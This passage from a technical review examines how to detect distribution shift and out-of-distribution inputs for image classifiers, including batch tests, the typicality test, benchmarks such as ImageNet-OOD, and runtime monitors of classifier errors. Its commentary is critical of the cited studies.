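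Their breakdown by dataset and shift, for batches of 1,000, suggests why the choice of reduction matters. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of KS test detected none of the adversarial shifts and MMD detected 7%. Adversarial changes barely alter the distribution of pixel values but are designed to alter the classifier's output. In the 2018 results, tests on those outputs detected 83% of adversarial shifts, averaged over MNIST and CIFAR-10.

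When images of one class were removed, MMD detected 60% of shifts on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the KS tests detected at most 27% and 13%. By the mixture equation, removing these images changes P(X) as well as P(Y), although Pullu and colleagues describe the shift as a change in P(Y) rather than P(X). A test without labels can detect only the change in P(X).

They then tried batch tests on one of Trendyol's tables, which had 137.5 million rows of data for recommending products. The table had no usable outcome column, so they made a yes/no label from similarity measures and changed the labelling rule partway through. They split the rows into 50 blocks of about 2.75 million and compared each block with a fixed reference sample.

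When the new rule changed about a quarter of the labels in a fully affected block, a test using a fast approximation of MMD flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks and 3.2% of the others. When it changed about 1.4% of the labels, the test flagged none of the affected blocks.

The samples were probably large enough to reveal the weaker change. It raises the share of positive labels from about 22.0% to 22.5%, which is over four standard errors at this sample size, so a plain count of that one column might have caught it. The MMD test compared eleven columns together, which can dilute a change in one of them. Its threshold also came from 29 unaffected blocks and was largely determined by one unusual block, where product collections were 19% larger on average than in the reference data for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Real data shifts for many ordinary reasons, and a threshold high enough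 to allow for those shifts also hides small changes that matter.

KS tests on individual columns flagged every block, affected or not. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to two columns of identification numbers, which differed between the reference sample and the blocks because of how they had selected the rows. They caution that all these results come from one table and a single run of each scenario.

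### Typicality: a batch test for generative models

Batch testing also partly addresses the problem that density models can give OOD images a higher density than ID ones. For example, the generative model Glow, when trained on CIFAR-10, gives higher density to SVHN images than to its own training images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation and a test based on it.

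For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Nobody will ever see that sequence, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads, though each is less probable. Information theorists call the sequences with about 600 heads the typical set.

The same happens with images. In a normal distribution over images of 3,072 numbers, where each number varies independently around a plain grey image with a standard deviation of one unit, the grey image has the highest density. But random draws almost always lie between 53 and 58 units away from it, close to √3072 ≈ 55. An image can therefore be suspicious because its density is too high, and a detector that flags only low density will accept it.

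The typicality test flags departures in either direction. It takes the average of −log p(x) over the training images, where p is the model's density, and compares it with the same average over a batch of M new images:

ε = | average of −log p over the batch − average of −log p over the training data |

To set the threshold, one repeatedly draws batches of M images from held-out familiar data, computes ε for each, and takes the value that 99% of them do not exceed. The share of batches that the test flagged was:

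| Model and training data | Batches drawn from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test is weak on very small batches and would generally be weaker on single images, for the same reason as in the camera example. −log p varies widely among familiar images, and its range overlaps the range for unfamiliar ones. The test accepts any image that falls in the overlap, whichever dataset it came from. Averaging over M images narrows the spread by a factor of √M and leaves the distance between the two means unchanged.

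Larger batches do not help either when the two density distributions have the same centre. PixelCNN, another generative model, gave letters and clothing nearly identical distributions of density, so the test almost never flagged the letters. MMD, which uses more than the density, flagged all the batches of 10. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities, batches of CIFAR images were even closer to the training average than new celebrity photographs were.

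The test also had difficulty detecting CIFAR-100 with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, flagging only about 20% of batches even at 150 images per batch. The images in the two datasets are probably similar in the ways that affect the density. Nalisnick and colleagues instead attribute the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, which is doubtful because the two are separate collections with different classes.

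The test also compares only averages. If a batch mixed very smooth images, which tend to get high density, with very noisy ones, which tend to get low density, the differences could cancel out and the batch would pass. Checking each image against both a lower and an upper threshold would catch both kinds.

### Detection delay

A batch test cannot raise an alarm until the batch is complete. Depending on the size of the shift, it may still be faster than judging inputs one at a time.

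Two detectors use the earlier scores, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both are set to give one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary inputs. One judges each input alone, with a threshold of 3.09. The other averages the scores in successive batches of 50, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per batch. The shift begins at a random point within a batch and affects every input from then on.

| Size of the shift | Inputs until an alarm, judged singly | Inputs until an alarm, batches of 50 |
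|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | about 210 | about 50 |
| 4 standard deviations | about 1 | about 28 |

The batch test detects the small shift about four times as fast. For the large shift, it is delayed until the current batch fills, although the first shifted input would usually have been enough to detect it.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared the two approaches for drones, which have limited computing power and sometimes little time to react. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others from different places and cameras, using only classes that the collections shared. On one of the new collections, the accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

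With that network and collection, six sample-level detectors reached AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Mahalanobis distance did best but was the slowest, at 3.7 milliseconds per image, while the maximum logit reached 0.73 in 0.15 milliseconds. The FPR95 was at least 83% for all six, meaning that a detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would also have accepted at least 83% of the shifted ones.

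The batch tests, run on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, generally detected the shift more reliably as the window grew. Some needed large windows, but the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, did well even with 16 images. Almansour and Tonguz conclude that window-level methods generally detect shifts better but take longer to compute, while sample-level methods respond faster but with modest accuracy.

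The two sets of results are hard to compare directly. The measure for windows is the share of shifted windows that a test flags, so a test that flagged every window would score 100%. Frequent false alarms are a real risk with ready-made thresholds. In Pullu and colleagues' image experiments, one test with a fixed threshold raised an alarm in 50% to 100% of comparisons where nothing had changed.

Almansour and Tonguz's measured times also exclude the time needed to fill a window, because it depends on how fast images arrive. At one image per second, a window of 64 takes over a minute to fill, while scoring a single image takes a few milliseconds. A faster camera shortens the wait, but successive pictures then overlap, so 64 of them provide much less evidence than 64 independent images would. If a drone spends a whole window over one harbour, a test that assumes independent images may raise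 an alarm because every picture shows boats, even when the training data contained plenty of harbours.

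## Do detectors respond to the shift they are named for?

Under the taxonomy, open-set recognition and OOD detection both aim to detect new classes, so a method that does well in one field should do well in the other. A detector from either field should also reject the fox and accept the cat at night. Experiments support the first prediction fairly well on small images, but they mostly contradict the second.

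Ordinary pairs of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN cannot test the second prediction, because both shifts occur at once.

### Each field's methods on the other's benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran methods from both OOD detection and open-set recognition on both fields' benchmarks. For the OOD detection benchmarks, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on all of CIFAR-10 and tested it against six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. For the open-set recognition benchmarks, they trained on some of the classes in CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet and tested on the remaining classes or on classes from CIFAR-100.

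They compared ordinary training with a specialised method from each field. ARPL+CS, from open-set recognition, learns points in feature space that lie far from every known class. Outlier exposure, from OOD detection, adds a second term to the training objective:

loss = CE(prediction for x, correct label) + α × CE(prediction for x′, equal probability for every class)

Here x is a training image and x′ is an image from an auxiliary set of outliers. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target, and α sets the weight of the second term. If the cat-and-dog classifier gives an outlier a 90% probability of "cat", the cross-entropy in the second term is 1.20. At 50% for each label it is 0.69, the lowest possible value, so training pushes the classifier toward equal probabilities for outliers.

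With the maximum logit as the score, the average AUROCs were:

| Training | Six OOD datasets | Four open-set tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| ARPL+CS | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Outlier exposure, 300,000 random images | 98.6% | 93.6% |

The three methods rank in the same order in both columns, and the scores mostly agree too. The maximum logit and the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which behaves like a smoothed maximum) did consistently well in both fields. One exception is GODIN, a trainable relative of ODIN, which averaged 97.2% on the OOD datasets, ahead of the maximum logit, but 86.2% on the open-set tests, behind even the softmax baseline at 88.9%.

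The benefit of outlier exposure also varies between datasets, which the averages don't show. It raised the AUROC by 3.7 to 6.9 points on the three open-set tests built from CIFAR classes, but lowered the AUROC from 81.3% to 80.2% on TinyImageNet. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, outlier exposure averaged 79.6% on the OOD datasets, compared with 79.8% for ordinary training. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images are the same size, so image size cannot explain why the advantage disappeared.

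### Large benchmarks that separate the shifts

Wang and colleagues then moved to larger datasets that each isolate one kind of shift. For semantic shift they used the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2022. In its ImageNet part, the known classes are those of ImageNet-1K, and the unknown ones come from the rest of the much larger ImageNet-21K. The other parts cover bird species, car models and aircraft types. Each part has an Easy and a Hard set of unknown classes.

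For covariate shift they used two datasets that show ImageNet-1K classes in unusual forms. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions. Here a detector succeeds by flagging an image even though the classifier knows its class. (Whether it ought to flag such an image is a separate question, for which Wang and colleagues propose a measure called Outlier-Aware Accuracy.)

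The table gives average AUROCs for a larger network, ResNet-50, again with the maximum logit as the score.

| Training | Covariate shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 84.1% |
| ARPL+CS | 73.4% | 82.1% |
| Outlier exposure, scene photographs (Places) | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Outlier exposure, web photographs (YFCC15M) | 73.1% | 71.1% |

Ordinary training now does better in both columns. ARPL+CS does worse even on semantic shift, the problem it was designed for. The published semantic averages for outlier exposure differ slightly from the averages of the eight results behind them (81.0% for Places and 74.2% for YFCC15M), but the conclusion is the same either way.

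Scene photographs helped a little on the ImageNet part of the benchmark, raising the AUROC from 80.3% to 82.4% on the Easy classes and from 75.1% to 75.6% on the Hard ones. The losses came from the specialised parts, such as the Easy birds, where the AUROC fell from 88.3% to 79.2%. Training on photographs of kitchens and beaches probably does little to help a network detect unfamiliar bird species.

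In a test on fewer datasets with ordinary training, replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit improved detection of changes in how images look but barely improved detection of new classes. AUROC rose from 80.5% to 86.7% on ImageNet-R and from 64.6% to 67.9% on ImageNet-C. On new ImageNet classes, it rose only from 80.2% to 80.3% for the Easy set and from 75.01% to 75.05% for the Hard set.

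### Why outliers stopped helping

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of outlier exposure on small benchmarks to overlap between the auxiliary and test images, so the detector has in effect been trained on test data.

They measured the distance from the auxiliary images to each OOD dataset using nearest neighbours in feature space and a form of MMD that uses learned features. By both measures, detection was worse when the distance was larger. They also searched the training and auxiliary images for the nearest neighbours of individual OOD images. In the small-scale tests the neighbours came from the auxiliary set, but in the large-scale tests they often came from the training set.

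A correlation across datasets could have other causes, because OOD images far from the auxiliary set may be hard to detect for unrelated reasons. Changing only the auxiliary outliers is a more direct test. When Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classes with YFCC15M in place of the 300,000 random images, the average on the OOD datasets fell from 98.6% to 97.6%. The average on the open-set tests fell from 93.6% to 88.6%, below the 90.3% that ordinary training achieves without outliers.

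Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence in a smaller experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and gave it a third class, "other", containing cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other" because they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the known classes.

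Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one of them with outliers, and tested both on altered images of the known classes. The network trained with outliers was over 10% less accurate. It had learned to give uncertain predictions for many unfamiliar-looking images, including some that it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

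### ImageNet-OOD

Wang and colleagues studied several training methods on one main architecture. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) instead compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained in roughly the same way. This comparison required OOD images that differed from ImageNet-1K in class and in as little else as possible.

Existing collections had two faults. Some contained known classes under other names. For example, one included "pastry dough", although ImageNet-1K has a class called "dough". Others took their images from a different source, so the photographs differed in style as well as content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took their images from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected it in the same way as ImageNet-1K, and removed classes in several steps:

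- They removed the ImageNet-1K classes along with every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" is out because it could include ice cream, a known class.
- They removed everything under "organism", because the category tree handles living things inconsistently. For instance, it does not place "cattle" under "herbivore".
- They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as known at a more general level. A network that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then an unusual animal rather than a new class.
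- They spent 20 hours choosing among the remaining classes by eye and another six hours removing mislabelled images. This eliminated pairs such as viola and violin, which people confuse in photographs.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. The third step in its construction addresses the problem that the label set decides which shifts are semantic. Because the second step excludes all living things, results on ImageNet-OOD are about new objects, foods and scenes, and a classifier of animals might behave differently.

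The table shows average AUROCs for five of the nine scores. OpenImage-O contains hand-checked images of new classes from a different source. In the last two columns, the in-distribution images are artistic renditions or sketches of known classes, and the detector should rate them as more familiar than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. ASH-B discards most of the network's late activations before computing a score.

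| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |

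Newer scores beat the softmax baseline by up to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but none of the nine beat it by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. The two sets differ in more than style, so the choice of classes may explain part of the difference, but the result matches what Wang and colleagues found on new ImageNet classes.

Every figure in the last two columns is below 50%. This means that all five scores ranked an ordinary photograph of a new class as more familiar than a sketch of a known class in more than half of the pairs. ViM did so in about two thirds of pairs, and the softmax baseline, the oldest of the five, did so least often.

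Sketches might simply be further from ordinary photographs than the new classes are. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, according to how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. They measured this distance with a network that had never trained on ImageNet. At equal distances, ViM, the energy score and ReAct (which caps unusually large activations) still detected the artistic renditions better than the new classes, a statistically significant difference. However, if that network's features capture little about style, the distances will underestimate how unusual paintings look, and the groups will be poorly matched.

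A photograph of an ostrich shows the effect without any such measure. The classifier recognised it with almost 100% confidence, and three newer scores ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After a simple zoom, the classifier was still 98% confident in the same label, but the ostrich ranked as more familiar than only 83.7% of the ImageNet-OOD images under the energy score, 61.6% under ViM and 61.4% under ReAct.

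Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also ran the scores on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no in-distribution, so every AUROC should be close to 50%. The AUROCs were close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the scores confidently flagged blurred images as OOD and rated noisy images as familiar. Some of the response to covariate shift therefore comes from the network's structure and the image statistics, before any learning. These don't explain all of it, because the untrained networks tended to rate the artistic renditions as familiar, whereas trained networks rate them as strange.

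Even the small gain of the maximum logit over the softmax score on ImageNet-OOD came from giving higher ranks to ImageNet-1K images that the classifier got wrong. The two scores ranked new classes almost identically. AUROC compares ID images with OOD images, so it rises when an ID image moves above an OOD image, even if the OOD scores stay the same. Suppose two correctly classified images have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, a misclassified one has 0.4, and two OOD images have 0.5 and 0.3. Five of the six ID-OOD pairs are in the right order. Raising the misclassified image to 0.6 gives a perfect AUROC without changing either OOD score.

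### Distance, uncertainty and membership

Li and colleagues offer a reason why better scores have not become better at finding new classes. Their argument is that the scores measure something else. A feature-based score such as Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. A score based on logits measures how sure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Whether an input came from a different distribution is another quantity again. By Bayes' rule,

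P(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / [π p(x | OOD) + (1 − π) p(x | ID)]

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD. A classifier that trained only to tell known classes apart estimates none of the terms on the right.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they then showed it images of dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features almost coincided with the cats', because dogs share whatever distinguishes cats from airplanes and trucks. A score based on the logits would have the same difficulty, since the logits are computed from the same features.

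A network with three classes is an extreme case because it has so few distinctions to learn. To see how much information larger networks contain, Li and colleagues fitted what they call an oracle to four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, then used to separate new images of both kinds. A real detector never sees the OOD images in advance, so the oracle stands in for the best possible feature-based detector. On ImageNet-OOD, it could not cleanly separate the two groups for any of the networks.

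Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. If the ID features formed a ball and the OOD features formed a shell around it, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. Flat boundaries work better in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, so the oracle is probably a reasonable guide, but a more flexible classifier could have a lower error.

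Mahalanobis distance falls short of the oracle for a different reason. The features often do contain the difference, but only in a few directions, and variation in the others masks it. Suppose foxes differ from the training animals by an average of three standard deviations in one feature and are otherwise ordinary. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC of about 0.97. If it also uses 99 uninformative features, the squared distance averages 100 for ordinary animals, with a standard deviation of 14, and only 109 for foxes. The AUROC drops to about 0.67.

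Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose the most useful directions, and keeping only those improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. The useful directions were different for each OOD dataset, and those chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. An engineer therefore can't choose the directions without knowing what kind of OOD data will arrive.

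A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is OOD. Many ImageNet photographs are ID but contain several objects, so more than one label fits and the classifier is rightly unsure. Logit-based scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also confident about photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, and the scores detected them about as well as guessing would. Over 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

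Li and colleagues report similar failures for text, but one of their examples can be read differently. They tested a language model trained on MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted SNLI as OOD, and all four scores accepted at least 95% of its examples. But SNLI uses the same three labels, with sentences drawn from image captions. By the usual definitions this is covariate shift, so a detector of new classes should accept these examples.

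Measuring uncertainty more carefully does not solve this problem. Some methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from limited data, by considering many settings of the network's weights that fit the training set. As an engineer collects more photographs of cats and dogs, fewer settings remain plausible and this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though a fox is still neither a cat nor a dog. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection became worse as the training set grew.

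A density model estimates one term in the formula, p(x | ID), but Li and colleagues show that a better estimate can make detection worse. In their example, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data has a density that peaks at 0 and falls on both sides, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model centred far to the left has a density that falls steadily across the data as values increase. This ranks the inputs in the best possible order and gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

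The terrible model does better only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If they had a mean of −2, its AUROC would be about 0.08. This supports the general point that no score is best without some assumption about the OOD inputs.

Typicality has the same weakness because it depends on which property someone chooses to measure. The plain grey image from the earlier example is highly unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in its average pixel value.

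### What wider pretraining changes

The argument about the dogs depends on the network having learned only from the known classes. A network pretrained on a much broader collection may have features that separate cats from dogs, even if its present task is to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. Li and colleagues accept this, and write that pretraining on diverse data "softens the misspecification".

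In their measurements, a detector using the maximum logit of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K accepted 84.6% of the ImageNet-OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data without labels, it accepted 44.8%. The oracle's error on that network was still over 5%, and the best ordinary detector did much worse than the oracle. For these models, the evidence of failure now comes from experiments rather than from the argument about missing features.

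In another comparison of 54 models, the best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. These networks had already seen the "new" classes, because ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images. Someone who defines OOD by the training data would therefore discount the result, but it would be acceptable to someone who defines OOD by the user's list of classes, as Ming and colleagues do for CLIP. Under that definition, the known classes are still those of ImageNet-1K, and prior knowledge of the others is an advantage that a real system might also have.

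The CLIP models in that comparison had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so they worked as ordinary classifiers. The experiment therefore does not cover systems that compare an image with a list of names, or with a phrase such as "a photo of something". Such systems can fail for other reasons, as Miller and colleagues found when they removed the correct name from the list, but the user can at least change the names or phrases.

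*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares a wide range of scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, and finds patterns that could help an engineer choose among them. It groups OOD datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. Simple softmax-based scores were best at finding misclassified images. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly a simplified version of the features reproduces the original.

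They then tried to predict, without any OOD data, which scores would suit a given network. As a classifier trains, its features for each class tend to shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. The predictor used eight measurements of how far this had gone. They fitted it on one convolutional network, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The predictor's shortlists of scores reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score.

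This qualifies the claim that nothing can be chosen in advance, since a network's own geometry helps in picking a score. It does not address the rest of Li and colleagues' argument. The shortfall is relative to the best existing score, which may itself be much worse than the oracle. The near, mid and far groups also sort shifts by size and do not separate semantic from covariate shift.

### One score for several shifts

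When a detector responds to both kinds of shift, the size of its score may not show which one occurred. Jaziri and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and five kinds of OOD input: butterflies, handwritten digits, horizontally flipped images, images with 20% of the pixels blacked out, and adversarial images. The scores for each kind differed from those for ordinary images, but the scores for the five kinds overlapped heavily.

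The order was similar under all the plotted scores. Flipped and adversarial images were close to the ordinary ones, while butterflies and digits were further away. The new classes therefore scored as more unusual than at least two of the covariate shifts, the reverse of what happened with sketches and ImageNet-OOD. An input's score seems to reflect how large the change is, so a mildly different new class and a severe change of style can get similar scores.

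Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to predict the type of an OOD input from its score alone. It was right 49.6% of the time with the Mahalanobis score and 43.1% with the energy score. Random guessing among the five equally common types would be right 20% of the time. A single score therefore carries some information about the type of shift, but too little to identify the type reliably. The five types are particular datasets and corruptions, so these figures do not measure how well a score separates semantic from covariate shift.

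They also prove that no single score can detect every difference. Suppose a detector gives the same score to two groups of familiar images, A and B, which are equally common in training. One deployment has 60% A and 40% B, and another has the reverse. The scores have the same distribution in both deployments and in training, so no test on the scores alone can tell the three apart, however many inputs it sees. The proof constructs its examples by changing the proportions of images that could already occur. That is closer to label shift than to the arrival of foxes, so the case against using one score to separate semantic from covariate shift depends on the experiments.

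Several numbers per input can carry more information. Wang and colleagues recorded the largest activation at four depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10 classes. For unknown classes from the same dataset, the early layers responded much as they did to familiar images, and only the later layers responded differently. For house numbers, the early layers already responded very differently, while the later layers' responses were closer to those for familiar images. This fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and textures and later layers combine them into objects. A change of style and a change of class may therefore show up at different depths, although Wang and colleagues show this only in plots and do not build a detector from it.

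Jaziri and colleagues built a detector called DISC. It adds noise to an image at several strengths, restores it each time with a diffusion model (a generator that learns to remove noise), and compares the noisy and restored versions on measures such as pixel error, texture and perceptual similarity. On CIFAR-10, a network given all these measurements identified the type of shift correctly 71.3% of the time. A network given the scores of ten existing detectors reached 70.8%, so most of the improvement over a single score on that dataset came from using more than one number.

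On ImageNet, DISC's accuracy was 62.0%, against 33.7% for the combined detectors. Several of the existing scores could barely detect the OOD inputs, with AUROCs close to 50%, so they had little information to combine. DISC is slower than a single-pass score because it needs many passes through the diffusion model for each image. The ImageNet accuracies above also assume labelled examples of every type of shift. When Jaziri and colleagues gave DISC only the number of types and used clustering to group the images, its accuracy fell to 47.8%.

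## Reject the shifted input or classify it?

Even if a detector could name the type of shift, we would still have to decide what to do with the input, and researchers have given several incompatible answers. A robust classifier should label the night-time cat correctly, but a covariate-shift benchmark gives a detector credit for flagging it. Two teams can therefore grade the same response to the same photograph in opposite ways.

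### Counting shifted inputs as familiar

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that a detector should accept covariate-shifted inputs. They object that most benchmarks leave out such inputs or treat them as OOD, although the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. Their "full-spectrum" benchmarks divide the test data into four groups, two of which count as in-distribution. The table shows two of their three benchmarks.

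| Group | Digits | Chest X-rays for COVID-19 | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ID | MNIST | X-rays from one image collection | Accept |
| Covariate-shifted ID | House numbers (SVHN) and a second set of digits (USPS) | X-rays from two other sources | Accept |
| Near-OOD | Letters and clothing | Bone X-rays and CT scans | Reject |
| Far-OOD | Textures, objects and scenes | Digits, objects and textures | Reject |

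When Yang, Zhou and Liu ran the energy score on the digits benchmark, it failed to separate the ID groups from the OOD groups.

They proposed a score called SEM that tries to ignore style. It assumes that an image's features x consist of a semantic part x_s and a non-semantic part x_n, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). Dividing by the second factor leaves the first:

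SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log [ p(x) / p(x_n) ]

They estimate p(x) from the network's last features, and p(x_n) from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect style.

Suppose a cat at night has p(x_s) = 0.5 and p(x_n) = 0.01, and a fox by day has p(x_s) = 0.01 and p(x_n) = 0.5. Both have p(x) = 0.005, so a detector that uses p(x) alone cannot distinguish them. Dividing p(x) by p(x_n) gives 0.5 for the cat and 0.01 for the fox.

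Yang, Zhou and Liu report that SEM clearly outperforms existing scores on all three benchmarks. But the independence assumption is doubtful when style correlates with class. If nearly all the training cats are indoors and nearly all the dogs are on grass, the colours and textures of the background help identify the animal, and the division removes some of that information.

The label set also complicates this decision. The X-ray benchmark counts CT scans of COVID-19 patients as OOD. If the label is "infected", a CT scan of an infected patient is a known class in an unfamiliar kind of image, which is covariate shift by the usual definitions. Rejecting the scan is still sensible, even though it shows no new class, because a model trained on chest X-rays is not meant to read CT scans.

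### Leaving the choice to the application

The generalized OOD survey describes OOD inputs as coming from a distribution that the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise to. Whether an input is OOD can therefore depend on what the model's developers want as well as on what the model can do.

Under this description, a hospital may reject every X-ray from an unfamiliar machine because nobody has checked the classifier on that machine's images, even if it would classify most of them correctly. The developers of a policy that learned to play one video game may want it to stop when somebody loads a different game, even if its moves would work there. A photo-sorting app can use the same description to accept cat photos taken at any time of day.

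The description fits all these cases only because it leaves the decision to whoever builds the system. Two hospitals could use the same classifier and the same X-rays and disagree about which X-rays are OOD. A benchmark has to fix the answer in advance, and in full-spectrum benchmarks the correct response to shifted inputs is to accept them.

### Asking whether the model is wrong

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) study runtime monitors, components that check a model's predictions while it is in use and discard the unsafe ones. They argue that such a monitor should catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is out of distribution, and that OOD detection is a proxy for this.

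They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct. If Ω(x) is the true answer for input x, the scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect monitor rejects exactly those inputs. Which inputs are in scope depends on the model. If one classifier labels the night-time cat correctly and another labels it a dog, the photograph is in scope for the first and out of scope for the second, even if both were trained on the same data.

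One of their reasons is that the boundary of a distribution is unclear. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing amounts and measured a classifier's accuracy:

| Brightness factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 37.9% |

Any cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar brightness would be arbitrary. At a brightness factor of 2, a detector that rejected every input would discard four correct answers for each error it caught.

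The classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary images, which a good OOD detector is supposed to accept. To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known ID and OOD labels of their test images. They paired each of three ID datasets with nine OOD sets and ran two networks on each pair, for 54 cases in all. In each group of nine, three sets had new classes, three had covariate shift (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three had adversarial attacks.

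Even in the new-class cases, the perfect OOD detector's median recall (the share of the classifier's errors that it caught) was below 93%. Recall was lower still under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where the detector also discarded many correct answers. It never discarded a correct answer in the new-class cases, because no known label is correct for a new class.

Recall also depends on the mix of test images. The perfect OOD detector catches every error on new-class images by definition, so the 93% would fall if those images were rarer in use. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently on OOD detection and error detection. For example, a detector called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on OOD detection.

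The change of target also affects how to build a monitor. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them. One classifier in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving out misclassified training images raised average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

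### One thousand inputs

Suppose that a classifier receives 1,000 inputs:

- 800 are familiar, and it classifies 760 of them correctly.
- 150 are covariate-shifted, and it classifies 120 of them correctly.
- 50 belong to new classes, so every answer is wrong.

It makes 40 + 30 + 50 = 120 errors. The table shows the results for detectors that do their own tasks perfectly. The last two columns give the total penalty if each accepted error counts as 1 and each refusal counts as either 0.1 or 0.3, whether or not the refused answer was correct.

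| Detector | Inputs accepted | Errors accepted | Correct answers discarded | Cost, refusal at 0.1 | Cost, refusal at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| New classes only | 950 | 70 | 0 | 75 | 85 |
| Any shift | 800 | 40 | 120 | 60 | 100 |
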